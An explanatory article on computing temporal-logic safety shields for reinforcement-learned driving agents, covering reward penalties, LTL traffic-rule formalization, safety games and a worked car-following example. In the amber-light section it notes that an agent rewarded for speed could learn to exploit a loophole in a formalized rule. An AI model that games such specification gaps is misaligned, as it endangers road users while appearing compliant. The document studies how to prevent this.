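# Temporal-logic shields for reinforcement-learned driving agents

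## What a shield does for a driving agent that learns

Reinforcement learning trains a controller, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent chooses actions, receives a number that rates what followed, and adjusts its choices to raise these numbers. Researchers have used this method to train driving agents for lane keeping, adaptive cruise control, overtaking and merging. Such agents can drive quite well, but nothing in the training guarantees that they will never steer into a wall. A shield is a second, much smaller program that prevents such actions. Engineers compute it in advance from a finite model of the road and a safety rule written in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of events. While the car drives, the shield blocks any action after which the car might no longer be able to follow the rule.

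### Learning to drive from rewards

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) trains a simulated car simple enough to show every part of the method. The car drives round a block in a square world 480 pixels wide. In each step it moves 3 pixels forward and can turn by up to 7.5 degrees. The *state*, the description of the situation that the agent receives, is four numbers: the car's two coordinates and the cosine and sine of its heading. On a real road, the state would also have to include anything else moving nearby. The *action* is one of eight headings to steer towards. The *reward* is positive for a step clockwise round the block and negative for a step the other way, and hitting a wall brings a penalty and a restart. A *policy* is a rule that assigns an action to every state. Here a neural network with three hidden layers rates the eight headings,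 and the policy uses these ratings to choose one.

At the start the ratings are uninformative, and the agent can improve them only through *exploration*, which means trying headings and recording the results. Taking the action with the best rating so far is called *exploitation*. A learning agent needs both, so during training it will sometimes take an action about which it has almost no evidence.

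The mathematical framework is the Markov decision process (MDP), which Alshiekh and colleagues write as a tuple (S, s_I, A, P, R). S is the set of states, s_I the initial state and A the set of actions. P gives a probability distribution over the next state for every state and action, and R gives a reward for every transition. "Markov" means that this distribution depends only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones. The agent seeks a policy with the highest expected *return*, the sum r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, in which the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99 and ten decisions a second, a crash ten seconds away counts about 37 per cent as much as an immediate one. The agent does not need to know P in advance, since it only has to act and observe.

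### Why a penalty for crashing guarantees nothing

The obvious way to make an agent that learns to drive careful is to penalize it for crashing. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025), which covers work in the driving simulator CARLA, lists collision penalties among the most frequently used rewards.

The weakness of penalties shows during training, because an agent learns about a penalty by incurring it. In *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated delivery drone with a negative reward for every collision. The drone eventually learned to avoid collisions, but it had many while learning. Collisions in a simulator do no harm. A penalty may not eliminate crashes even by the end of training. The car that Alshiekh and colleagues trained with a crash penalty and no shield was still crashing when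 their simulation stopped.

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2016) argue in *Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* that rare accidents barely lower an agent's expected reward, so longer training or a moderately bigger penalty may not prevent them. Suppose an agent is learning to overtake. A drive without an accident earns a total between −1 and 1, a drive with an accident earns −r, and a fraction p of all drives ends in an accident. Accidents then contribute −pr to the expected reward. If r is 1,000 and one drive in 100,000 ends in an accident, that contribution is −0.01. A more aggressive policy that has accidents at this rate but completes one more overtake in every hundred drives can gain 0.02, so its expected reward is higher than that of a policy without accidents. To hold the accident probability down to p, the designer has to set r far above 1/p. For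 a target of one accident in a billion drives, the penalty has to be far above a billion.

Penalties of that size severely disrupt learning. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that the variance of the total reward is at least pr² − (pr + 1 − p)², which is roughly pr² once r is well above 1/p. With p = 10⁻⁹ and r = 10¹⁰, the standard deviation is more than 300,000, while the rewards from which the agent could learn good overtaking lie between −1 and 1. Many learning algorithms use sampled drives to estimate how to change the policy, and this much variance would make those estimates very unreliable. The algorithms would also need a billion drives, on average, to sample a single accident. A simulator that stages dangerous situations will produce accidents sooner, but somebody has to know which situations to stage. A penalised agent may well drive safely, but the penalty gives no grounds for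 being certain that it will.

Published reward functions have been far too lenient for the problem to arise in that form. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) examined nine and found that seven gave a higher score to a drive that crashes halfway to its destination than to staying parked. They also calculated how often a car must crash before a reward function scores driving no better than parking. If parking scores 0, a successful trip 1 and a crash −9, the break-even point is nine successful trips per crash. On a 10-kilometre route, with the crash at the halfway point, that is one collision every 95 kilometres. By the researchers' rough estimate, even the strictest of the nine would favour driving over parking at 2,000 times the crash rate of drunk 16- and 17-year-olds in the United States. One of the nine came from a racing video game, where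 real-world standards hardly apply, and designers may have grown stricter since 2021.

Larger penalties can also cause problems. Knox and colleagues point out that an agent that still drives badly can correctly learn that it should not move at all, and then get stuck there. According to *Separated Proportional-Integral Lagrangian for Chance Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021), a large penalty tends to make training oscillate without settling on a safe policy, while a small one leaves the safety constraint unmet. In *Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Guarantees for Autonomous Driving* (2019), the collision penalty ranged from 1 to 5, against a reward of 1 for arriving. Changing it together with the penalty for each action produced different trade-offs between safety and speed, as expected when an agent weighs the collision penalty against its other rewards and penalties.

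A more principled variant takes safety out of the reward and treats it as a constraint. Because shaping the reward gives no formal guarantee, *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance* (2026) adds to the MDP a separate safety cost, whose expected long-run total must stay below a threshold. The designer can state a tolerable level of risk directly, without guessing the penalty that produces it. But the threshold limits an average over many drives, so a single drive can still go badly wrong. Könighofer and colleagues sort safe reinforcement learning into work that shapes the reward, work that adds such a cost, and work that blocks unsafe actions while the system runs, as shields do.

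### A component outside the learning

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues conclude that hard safety constraints belong outside the learning framework. In their design, the learned part only sets aims, such as a target speed, a position in the lane and which cars to let pass. A non-learning planner then searches for a trajectory that serves those aims within the constraints. A shield instead controls which of the agent's actions reach the car, without dividing the agent into learned and non-learning parts.

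The idea of a shield came from hardware. *Shield Synthesis* (Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues, 2015) dealt with reactive systems, which respond to a continuing stream of inputs with a stream of outputs, and in particular with designs too complex to verify in full. Its example is a traffic-light controller where a highway crosses a farm road. The controller may use car sensors, pedestrian buttons, the time of day and even the weather, but it must follow three rules. The two roads must never have green together, both must have red when an emergency vehicle approaches, and both must be red for an interval before green passes from one road to the other. The shield reads the controller's inputs and outputs and changes an output only when it would break one of these rules.

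Runtime enforcement means making a running program keep to a rule. Earlier methods included halting the program when it violated the rule and delaying its actions until they had proved safe. Neither method works for a traffic light or for a car at speed, because the car's steering and brakes need a command at every step.

Bloem and colleagues give a shield two aims. *Correctness* means that the controller and the shield together satisfy the rules, even where the controller alone would break them. *Minimal interference* means that the shield changes the controller's output only when necessary, and as little as possible. Without the second aim, correctness would be trivial to achieve. A circuit that always shows red to both roads satisfies all three rules, and a shield that never lets a car leave its parking space would be correct in the same way.

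Two years later, Alshiekh and colleagues applied the idea to learning agents in a preprint that became a paper at the 2018 AAAI conference on artificial intelligence. They define safe reinforcement learning as "learning an optimal policy while satisfying a temporal logic safety specification", and they require the agent to satisfy the specification both during and after learning. A safety specification is a rule whose every violation shows up after finitely many steps, such as "never hit a wall". The agent therefore may not break the rule even once, whether to explore or to gain more reward.

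A shield has to act well before anything visibly goes wrong. Alshiekh and colleagues use the example of a car heading for a cliff. At 20 metres per second, with brakes that reduce its speed by 5 metres per second every second, the car needs 40 metres to stop. If the agent chooses another second at full speed when the car is 45 metres from the edge, the car will have only 25 metres left and be unable to stop in time. The shield therefore has to forbid that choice at 45 metres. For a learning agent, minimal interference means that the shield forbids an action only if, according to the model, it could lead to a violation that the agent could not prevent afterwards.

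In their lecture slides *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Shields*, Alechina and Logan describe a shield as excluding an action only if it "must lead to an unsafe state". The shield constructed by Alshiekh and colleagues is stricter, removing an action if any behaviour of the surroundings that the model allows could force a violation, however unlikely that behaviour is. For example, if the model allows the lorry ahead to stop dead, the shield keeps the car far enough back to avoid a collision if it does.

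The shield requires no knowledge of the neural network. In the experiment with the car in the pixel world, the shield's only input is which side of the car, if any, has a wall less than 60 pixels away. Given its step length and turning limit, the car has a minimum turning radius of about 23 pixels, so it has room to avoid the wall if it starts to turn at 60. Alshiekh and colleagues computed this shield in two seconds. The computation doesn't use the network's weights, so an engineer could retrain or replace the network without changing the shield, provided that the available actions and the shield's input stay the same. The shield can act before the agent, offering it only safe actions (a preemptive shield), or after it, replacing unsafe ones (a post-posed shield).

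In a November 2025 review in *Communications of the ACM*, Könighofer and colleagues write that researchers first applied shielded learning to computer games and have only recently applied it to robotics and autonomous driving. They credit the first shields for reinforcement learning to their own 2017 journal article, also called *Shield synthesis*, and add that others, notably Fulton and Platzer, arrived at related ideas independently.

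### What goes into a shield

A shield works from a rule, a finite model and the current observation. The rule is translated into a safety automaton, a small state machine that checks the drive step by step and enters an error state when the rule is violated. The model, called an abstraction, groups many real driving states into one and describes how each group can lead to others. An algorithm computes the shield from the automaton and the model before the car moves, by solving a game in which the surroundings play against the agent. At run time, the shield uses the observation to determine which state of the model the car is in.

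Alshiekh and colleagues call the need for a model the main downside of their approach, but argue that it is unavoidable when the safe actions depend on the surroundings, because something has to describe those surroundings. Könighofer and colleagues stress that the guarantees are "always relative to the world model". If the model marks a dangerous state as harmless, the shield will let the car enter it. A faulty observation has the same effect, because a shield that keeps the car out of every state labelled "collision" does not correct a vision system that mistakes a cyclist for a shadow.

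In the pixel world, the gap between the model and the environment is small because the walls stand still and the simulator supplies the car's exact position. On a road, the car moves continuously, its sensors err, and other drivers do things the model doesn't include. A shield's proof is about the model, so its value for driving depends on how much of it still holds on the road.

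## Writing driving rules as temporal logic and automata

A shield can enforce a rule only if the rule is precise enough to classify every possible drive as compliant or not. "Keep a safe distance" is too vague until someone specifies which vehicles count, how much distance is safe and whether a brief lapse breaks the rule. The rule's writer must settle such questions to express it in linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli brought to the study of computer programs in 1977.

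### Propositions and operators

LTL treats a drive as an endless sequence of steps, each perhaps half a second long. In every step, each statement on a fixed list, such as "the light is red" or "the gap to the car ahead is below the minimum", is either true or false. These statements are the *atomic propositions*, and they are the only facts about the road that a formula can refer to. A *trace* σ₀σ₁σ₂… records which of them are true in each step.

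Formulas combine propositions with ¬ (not), ∧ (and), ∨ (or) and → (if … then). Four temporal operators relate a step to later steps. In the table, φ and ψ stand for any formulas.

| Formula | Holds at step i if | Driving example |
|---|---|---|
| X φ ("next") | φ holds at step i + 1 | X braking: the car brakes in the next step |
| G φ ("always") | φ holds at step i and at every later step | G ¬collision: the car never collides |
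| F φ ("eventually") | φ holds at step i or at some later step | F parked: the car parks sooner or later |
| φ U ψ ("until") | ψ holds at some step k ≥ i, and φ holds at every step from i to k − 1 | stopped U green: the car stays stopped until the light is green |

A trace satisfies a formula if the formula holds at step 0. "Until" is stricter here than in everyday English, because stopped U green is false if the light never turns green, even if the car waits forever. Operators can be nested. For example, GF moving means that at every step the car is moving or will move later, so it never stops permanently.

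### Safety rules and their automata

Every trace that violates a safety specification starts with a *bad prefix*, a finite sequence of steps that violates the specification no matter what follows. For "never hit a wall", the bad prefix ends with the collision.

The simplest safety rules are *invariants*, such as G(gap ≥ minimum), "never closer than the minimum gap". A single snapshot of the road is enough to check one. Other safety rules need a memory. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a valve on a water tank that must keep each new setting for at least three seconds to limit wear. A rule against weaving between lanes can take the same form. After a lane change, the car may not make another for two steps:

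G(change → X¬change ∧ XX¬change)

The proposition "change" must be true only in the step in which a lane change begins. If it stayed true throughout the manoeuvre, the rule would forbid every lane change that lasts longer than one step. Whether a new change is legal depends on the two steps before it, so a snapshot is not enough to check the rule.

A safety automaton stores just enough of the past to decide. Alshiekh and colleagues write it as a tuple (Q, q₀, Σ, δ, F). Q is a finite set of states, q₀ the initial state and Σ the set of possible inputs. The function δ gives the next state for each state and input, and F contains the safe states. A trace satisfies the rule if the automaton visits only safe states. The lane-change rule needs three of them and an error state:

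| State | What happened before | Next state if no change | Next state if change |
|---|---|---|---|
| q₀ | no change in the two previous steps | q₀ | q₁ |
| q₁ | a change in the previous step | q₂ | error |
| q₂ | a change two steps ago | q₀ | error |
| error | a violation | error | error |

If a car changes lanes, keeps its lane for two steps, changes again and then keeps its lane for one step, the automaton passes through q₀, q₁, q₂, q₀, q₁ and q₂. All of these states are safe, so the sequence is legal. If the car instead changes lanes, keeps its lane for only one step and changes again, the automaton goes from q₀ through q₁ and q₂ to the error state. Those three steps are a bad prefix because the automaton can't leave the error state, so no later action can make the sequence legal.

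For this rule, a shield could work from the automaton alone by refusing lane changes in q₁ and q₂, because the car decides when to change lanes. The gap rule is harder because the car ahead also affects the gap, so the shield has to combine the automaton with a model of the road and look ahead.

### Goals that safety rules leave out

"Eventually clear the junction", written F clear, is a *liveness* rule rather than a safety rule, which means it requires something good to happen at some point. A car that has stood in the junction for an hour has not yet broken the rule, because it might drive off in the next step. A shield that enforces only safety rules may let a car stand in the junction forever.

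Adding a deadline turns the goal into a safety rule. A car breaks the rule "clear the junction within 20 steps of entering it" if it is still in the junction when the time runs out, and its run up to that point is a bad prefix. But traffic beyond the junction may make the deadline impossible to meet, so the shield would have to keep the car from entering until its exit is certain to be free in time.

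Another approach keeps goals that have no deadline. In *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning*, Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues (2025) compute shields from generalized reactivity of rank 1, or GR(1), a fragment of LTL. A GR(1) specification has the form "assumptions about the environment → guarantees by the system". Both sides may contain starting conditions, rules for each step, and goals of the form GF, meaning that something happens again and again. The restriction to GR(1) makes computation practical because finding a strategy takes polynomial time, while for LTL in general it takes time doubly exponential in the length of the formula.

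The resulting shield blocks any action that might make the goals unreachable, provided the assumptions hold, but it does not make the agent pursue them. Georgescu and colleagues state that liveness stays achievable but is "strictly not enforced", so a car with such a shield might never clear the junction even though it always could.

Their method also repairs a specification when one of its assumptions proves false. In Minepump, a standard test problem, a pump must run after high water and stay off after methane, which it could ignite. The original specification assumes that the two never occur together. When they do, the guarantees contradict each other. The repair program drops the false assumption, requires pumping only when there is no methane, and computes a new shield. In ten training runs, agents with this adaptive shield met the repaired guarantees throughout the evaluation, while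 agents with a fixed shield for both original guarantees failed every time. Because the repaired guarantees are weaker, meeting them does not mean that the pump always ran after high water.

The other test was the Atari submarine game Seaquest, in which Georgescu and colleagues made the oxygen drain twice as fast below a certain level. The adaptive shield kept the submarine from running out of oxygen but gave up some goals of reaching divers, while a fixed shield based on the old oxygen model failed. They did not test the method on driving. It pauses the agent's normal operation during a repair, which would be an additional difficulty there because a car at motorway speed still needs steering and braking commands.

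### Turning traffic law into formulas

Legislators write traffic law for drivers and judges, who can interpret vague phrases. In *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues (2020) based their motorway rules on the German road traffic regulations, the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, court decisions and advice from lawyers. They first restated each rule in precise everyday language that lawyers could check, then defined the necessary predicates and wrote the formula. A *predicate* is a true-or-false test on the measured positions and speeds of vehicles, and its result serves as an atomic proposition.

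Their safe-distance rule reads, slightly simplified:

G(same lane ∧ other vehicle ahead ∧ ¬O[0, 3 s](cut-in begins) → safe distance)

The operator O means "at some time in the past", here within the last three seconds. The ego vehicle, the one the rule applies to, must therefore keep a safe distance from every vehicle ahead in its lane, but it has three seconds to restore the gap after another vehicle cuts in. Without this exception, the ego vehicle would break the rule whenever another driver squeezed in front of it.

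The predicate "safe distance" contains a formula of its own. If the ego vehicle drives at speed v and can brake at a, and the vehicle ahead drives at v′ and can brake at a′, the gap must exceed

v²/(2a) − v′²/(2a′) + v·t

where t is the reaction time. Maierhofer and colleagues set a to 10 m/s², a′ to 10.5 m/s² and t to 0.3 seconds. Two cars at 108 km/h then need a gap of only about 11 metres. If the ego vehicle could brake at no more than 8 m/s², the same formula would require 22 metres. The logic is exact, but the safety of the rule depends on numbers that engineers choose.

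Other vague terms are defined with numbers. A vehicle is in congestion if at least three vehicles ahead of it in its lane are driving at 10 km/h or less. "Slightly higher speed" means a difference below 20 km/h. Both terms appear in the rule against driving faster than traffic in a lane to the left. The rule has several exceptions, including one that lets a driver pass a queue on the right at a slightly higher speed. In *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (2020), Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll split each rule into a premise and a conclusion in plain LTL and put exceptions into the premise. The shield is too strict if an exception is missing and allows illegal driving if an exception is too broad.

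Maierhofer and colleagues then checked several-second recordings of more than 2,500 vehicles. Of these vehicles, 62.92 per cent kept the safe distance and 36.56 per cent obeyed all the rules tested. Several rules were never broken, but only because the situations they govern, such as congestion, never arose. The drivers were human, so a road model in which everyone else obeys the law would often be wrong.

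A rule written for checking recordings can be hard for a shield to enforce because it may depend on later events. One of the motorway rules forbids moving into the rightmost lane if a vehicle ahead is about to join from the access ramp. The formula counts a vehicle as "about to join" if it does join later, which can be checked in a recording but not at the moment the shield must act. If the ego vehicle moves over first and the other vehicle then joins, the earlier move becomes a violation. To guarantee compliance, a shield would have to treat any vehicle on the ramp as one that might join.

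**Durations.** The three-second allowance after a cut-in uses metric temporal logic, which attaches time intervals to the operators. *TR2MTL* (2024), which uses language models to translate traffic rules into this logic, calls LTL unsuitable for durations. LTL can count steps, as the lane-change rule does, but the count depends on the length of a step. A three-second ban on lane changes covers six steps of half a second and needs seven safe states. With steps of a tenth of a second, it needs 31. If time advances in fixed steps and every interval has an upper limit, engineers can still turn a safety rule with durations into a finite automaton, though a larger one.

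The law does not always specify a duration. German law requires drivers to stop and give way at a stop sign, but does not say how long they must stop. A later paper, *Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic* (Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff, 2022), requires a standstill of three seconds in front of the line. About 90 per cent of vehicles recorded at two German junctions complied, but this figure includes the many vehicles that never passed a stop sign. Of the vehicles that did not comply, some rolled slowly across the line and some stopped on it or just past it.

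**Conflicts.** Suppose a car has just changed lanes when a lorry begins to move into it, and braking can no longer prevent a crash. The rule against collisions now requires another lane change, but the anti-weaving rule forbids one. A shield that enforces both rules must keep the car out of this situation, perhaps by blocking the first lane change whenever a lorry is near. If this is impossible in the model, no shield can enforce both rules. *Towards a Digital Highway Code using Formal Modelling and Verification* (2022) proposes running the automata of several rules in parallel to find such conflicts in advance. Designers can also rank the rules, as in work on Queensland's overtaking law described in *Extending Urban Multi-Lane Spatial Logic to Formalise Road Junction Rules* (2021). For a shield, the designer has to write the ranking into the formulas, here by permitting a second lane change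 when it is the only way to avoid a crash.

### What the amber light contributes

Even a clear rule may be impractical without assumptions about the surroundings. One example is "never cross the line on red", G(red → ¬cross), in a model that allows a light to switch from green to red at any step. A car travelling at v m/s and braking at 4 m/s² needs v²/8 metres to stop, or 24 metres at 50 km/h. If the light turned red when the car was closer than its stopping distance, the car could not avoid breaking the rule. The shield would therefore have to slow the car before every green light, to about 32 km/h at 10 metres from the line and 14 km/h at 2 metres.

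An amber phase makes this unnecessary if the specification assumes that red never follows green directly, written G(green → X(green ∨ amber)), and that amber lasts at least T seconds. When amber appears, a car farther from the line than its stopping distance, v²/(2a), can stop. A closer car will reach the line within v/(2a) seconds if it keeps its speed and nothing blocks its way. Every car therefore has a legal option if T is at least v/(2a). At 50 km/h and 4 m/s² this is 1.7 seconds, and a three-second amber phase is long enough for speeds up to 86 km/h. A delay before the car reacts would require a longer amber phase.

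The specification then requires that if the lights behave as assumed, the car never crosses on red. If a faulty light jumps from green to red, the "if" part is false, so the whole formula is true whatever the car does. The shield's proof is still valid, but it no longer guarantees that the car won't cross on red.

German law also restricts crossing on amber. In the version by Maierhofer and colleagues, the ego vehicle may not cross if it can stop before the junction without braking harder than 4 m/s². The printed formula appears to leave a loophole, because this ban applies only while stopping has remained possible since the light turned amber. A car that could have stopped but fails to brake will soon be too close to stop within that limit, and may then cross under the formula. An agent rewarded for fast progress could learn to exploit this. The loophole would close if the ban depended on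 whether the car could stop when the light turned amber.

### Automata as a source of training costs

An automaton can also influence training without blocking any action. *About Time* (Roy, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) adds clocks to automata and uses them to calculate rewards for rules such as slowing down for three seconds to let a pedestrian cross. *Integrating LTL Constraints into PPO for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses automata to calculate costs. Its method, PPO-LTL, builds on proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common learning algorithm that limits how much each update changes the policy. Under the lane-change rule, a PPO-LTL agent could make the illegal second change and incur a cost, whereas a shield would prevent the change.

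The automata follow the drive and issue a cost c when the agent violates a rule, with larger costs for more serious violations. PPO-LTL multiplies these costs by a factor λ and subtracts them from the signal that tells the agent how good its actions were. After each update it adjusts the factor:

λ ← max(0, λ + α(J − d))

J is the measured average cost, d is the permitted cost and α is the size of the adjustment. The penalty therefore grows when J exceeds d and shrinks when J is below d. This method needs no model of the road, and it can handle liveness rules by adding cost until the agent reaches the goal.

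Zhang and colleagues tested PPO-LTL in the CARLA simulator, with three training runs for each method. The stricter version of PPO-LTL had a collision rate of 0.143 ± 0.110, against 0.262 ± 0.115 for plain PPO. With so few runs and so much variation, the difference is weak evidence. The same table lists an average of 154 collisions for the stricter version and 8 for plain PPO, which makes the lower rate hard to interpret. In a simpler navigation task, plain PPO hit walls slightly less often than either version of PPO-LTL, at 3.7 per cent against 4.3 and 4.7.

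Zhang and colleagues also prove that, under assumptions about smoothness and bounded errors, training approaches the neighbourhood of a point at which small changes to the policy bring no further improvement. The theorem does not limit the number of violations in any drive, during training or afterwards. By contrast, Yüksel, Buyukkocak and Aksaray (2026), in *Shielded Reinforcement Learning Under Dynamic Temporal Logic Constraints*, enforce temporal rules from the start of training by correcting the agent's commands as it acts. They use signal temporal logic, a relative of LTL for real-valued quantities such as speed and distance.

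The shield that Zhang and colleagues included for comparison had the worst wall-collision rate of all the methods in the navigation task, at 12 per cent. Its collision rate in CARLA was 0.267, about the same as for plain PPO. They attribute the wall collisions to the shield's difficulty with continuous motion. A shield whose model covered every movement the vehicle could make would have prevented those collisions from any position where they were still avoidable.

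## Computing a shield by solving a safety game

A shield has to act while a violation can still be prevented. To determine when it can, Alshiekh and colleagues solve a safety game. They combine the rule's automaton with one that describes the surroundings, then compute the states of the combination from which the agent can stay safe forever.

### Labels and the abstraction

A road has too many states to list, and most of their detail is irrelevant to the rule. The first ingredient is therefore an *observer function* f: S → L, which assigns each state s of the MDP a label f(s) from a finite set L. In the pixel world, f maps the car's position and heading to the side of the car that is close to a wall. For a car following another, f could convert the measured distance and speed into whole numbers of cells. The shield receives only the labels instead of the full states, so it treats two situations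 alike if they have the same label and the same history of labels and actions.

The second input is the abstraction, which describes how labels can follow one another. Alshiekh and colleagues also write it as a safety automaton, (Q_M, m₀, L × A, δ_M, F_M), which reads a label and the agent's action at each step. This automaton enters its error state when an observation is impossible under the abstraction, not when an accident happens. Suppose a car is 5 cells behind another and moves forward 1 cell, and under the abstraction the car ahead can move 0 or 1 cells. The next label must then show a gap of 4 or 5, and a label with a gap of 2 sends the automaton to its error state.

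The abstraction is *faithful* if no real drive can ever do this. For every sequence of states s₀s₁s₂… and actions a₀a₁a₂… that the MDP can produce, the automaton must stay in F_M while it reads (f(s₀), a₀), (f(s₁), a₁) and so on. The condition works in one direction only. A faithful abstraction has to allow everything that can happen, but it may also allow things that never do. It contains no probabilities, and it can be finite even if the MDP has infinitely many states or nobody knows its exact dynamics. For the water tank with the valve that must keep each setting for three seconds, the model states only that an open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres per second and that 0 to 1 litre per second flows out. (For a grid of cells laid over continuous motion, faithfulness takes some work to establish.)

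### The product of rule and model

The rule's automaton (Q, q₀, L × A, δ, F) reads the same labels and actions, so the two automata can run side by side. A position in the game is a pair (q, m) of their states. In each round the environment player chooses a label l, the agent player answers with an action a, and both automata move:

δ_G((q, m), l, a) = (δ(q, (l, a)), δ_M(m, (l, a)))

The agent wins if the play stays forever in the safe set

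F_G = (F × Q_M) ∪ (Q × (Q_M \ F_M))

The first part contains the positions in which the car has kept the rule. The second contains those in which the observations have contradicted the model, which count as safe even if the car has broken the rule. Because the agent always wins from these positions, a program can merge them into a single *paradise state*. It can also merge the remaining positions, in which the car has broken the rule, into one error state.

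For the water tank, the product has 602 states after this merging. The resulting shield prevents the valve from being opened when the tank holds more than 93 litres. Once open, the valve has to stay open for three steps, during which up to 6 litres can flow in while nothing flows out, and the tank must stay below 100 litres. Deriving the 93-litre limit requires both the rule's automaton, which tracks how long the valve has been open, and the abstraction, which tracks the water level.

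A rule that can be checked from one snapshot, such as "never collide", has only one safe state, so the product is about as large as the abstraction. The rule against weaving between lanes has three safe states, so it would make the product up to three times as large.

### The winning region as a greatest fixed point

The winning region W contains the positions from which the agent can keep the play in F_G forever, whatever labels the environment player chooses. It can exclude positions in F_G, such as one where the car is already too close to the cliff to stop.

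The standard computation starts with all safe positions and repeatedly removes those that the agent cannot hold:

W₀ = F_G

Wᵢ₊₁ = {x ∈ Wᵢ : for every l ∈ L there is an a ∈ A with δ_G(x, l, a) ∈ Wᵢ}

The sets can only shrink, and the game is finite, so eventually a pass removes nothing. The remaining set, W, is a *fixed point* because another pass would leave it unchanged. It is the greatest fixed point because any set of safe positions in which the agent always has an action leading back into the set survives every pass, and so lies inside W. The empty set is also a fixed point, but a shield built on it would have no action to allow, so the computation has to start from the largest set.

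Könighofer and colleagues describe the same computation starting from the unsafe states instead. They repeatedly add "dangerous" states, from which the environment can force the play into a state already in the set. When the set stops growing, the states outside it form the winning region.

The shield then follows directly. In position x, after label l, it allows the actions

λ(x, l) = {a ∈ A : δ_G(x, l, a) ∈ W}

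This is the maximally permissive strategy.

### A car-following game

Take two cars in one lane, the ego vehicle behind a slow vehicle such as a tractor. The gap g is measured in cells, and the ego vehicle's speed v is 0, 1, 2 or 3 cells per step. In each step the agent lowers the speed by 1, holds it or raises it by 1, within those limits. With the new speed v′, the gap becomes

g′ = g − v′ + w

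where w is the number of cells that the vehicle ahead moves. The environment picks w from 0 and 1 after the agent has acted. The cars collide if the gap is 0 or less.

Here the agent moves first in each round, as in *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety* (Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner, 2026). The two players still alternate as they do in the product game, but a state (g, v) can now hold both the observation and the model's state. A state survives a pass if some permitted v′ leads to a surviving state both for w = 0 and for w = 1. All gaps of 7 cells or more can share one value, which keeps the game finite and leaves 28 collision-free states.

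A larger gap never makes the ego vehicle worse off, so the smallest surviving gap at each speed is enough to describe a whole set of surviving states. For the same reason, w = 0 is always the environment's most dangerous choice. The agent's safest choice is always to brake, or to stay stopped.

The computation starts with every state in which the gap is at least 1. In the first pass, a car at speed 3 can brake only to 2. If the tractor stands still, the gap shrinks by 2, so it must be at least 3 to leave a gap of 1. A car at speed 2 can brake to 1, so it needs a gap of at least 2. At speed 1 or 0, the car can be stationary in the next step, so a gap of 1 is enough.

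The second pass uses these new limits. A car at speed 3 still brakes to 2, but at speed 2 it now needs a gap of at least 2, so it must begin with a gap of at least 4. The other limits stay the same, and the third pass changes nothing.

| Smallest surviving gap | v = 0 | v = 1 | v = 2 | v = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W₀ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| W₁ | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| W₂ | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| W₃ = W | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |

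The computation has removed four states in which the cars have not collided: a gap of 1 at speed 2, and gaps of 1, 2 and 3 at speed 3. At speed 3 with a gap of 3, full braking still moves the ego vehicle forward by 2 cells and then by 1, which closes the gap. In general, the smallest safe gap at speed v is 1 + v(v − 1)/2, one cell more than the vehicle covers while braking to a stop.

The shield checks each action one step ahead. It allows a new speed v′ only if the worst-case gap after that step, g − v′, is at least the limit for v′.

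| New speed v′ | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on the gap afterwards | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Gap needed before the step | 1 | 2 | 4 | 7 |

At g = 5 and v = 2, the shield forbids accelerating to 3 because that would leave a gap of 2 or 3 cells at a speed that requires 4. Accelerating safely would need a starting gap of 7. The shield allows holding the speed, which leaves at least 3 cells where 2 are enough, and braking, which leaves at least 4 where 1 is enough.

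At g = 3 and v = 2, the shield allows only braking. Accelerating could cause a collision in the same step. Holding the speed leaves a gap of 1 or 2 cells, and the agent must choose before the tractor's move determines which. Two cells would be enough, but with one cell left a collision may be unavoidable.

The finished shield is very small. Alshiekh and colleagues note that a shield needs no memory beyond the error and paradise states if the rule concerns single snapshots and the model's state can be read from the latest label. Here the shield only has to compare the gap with 1, 2, 4 and 7.

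### Where the proofs rely on the model

The guarantees hold only if the game starts in W. If it doesn't, no shield can enforce the rule in that model, and the designer has to weaken the rule, change the starting conditions or find a more precise model.

Under the shield, a play that starts in W never leaves the safe set F_G. Whenever the current position is in W and the observer reports a label, at least one action leads to a position in W, by the definition of W, and the shield allows only such actions. The next position is therefore also in W, which lies inside F_G.

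Nothing so far depends on the model being right, but a position in F_G means only that either the car has kept the rule or the model has turned out to be wrong. To exclude the second possibility, Alshiekh and colleagues assume that the abstraction is faithful. A real drive then never takes the abstraction to its error state, so the rule's automaton must be in a safe state at every step. In the car-following game, this means assuming, among other things, that the vehicle ahead never rolls backwards and that nobody cuts in.

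The same argument rules out deadlock, where the shield leaves the agent no allowed action. W contains only positions where a suitable action exists for every label in L, including labels that are impossible under the model, so the shield avoids deadlock even if the abstraction is not faithful. After an impossible label, however, every action leads to the paradise state, so the shield allows all of them, whether or not they are safe.

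Minimal interference needs a different kind of argument, because it concerns what would have happened if the shield had allowed a blocked action a. The shield blocks a because it leads to a position outside W. *Games on Graphs* (2024) presents the theorem that every position in games of this type is winning for one of the two players, so the environment player has a strategy that forces a violation from any position outside W. The violation occurs after finitely many steps, and the strategy uses only labels that the abstraction allows, since the agent would win if the environment used any other label.

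Alshiekh and colleagues then construct a second MDP, in which every label the abstraction allows is equally likely. This environment also fits the abstraction. Its labels will sometimes match the worst-case opponent's moves exactly, so if the shield had allowed a, the probability of a violation would be above zero whatever the agent did afterwards. Any shield that guarantees the rule in every environment fitting the abstraction must therefore also block a.

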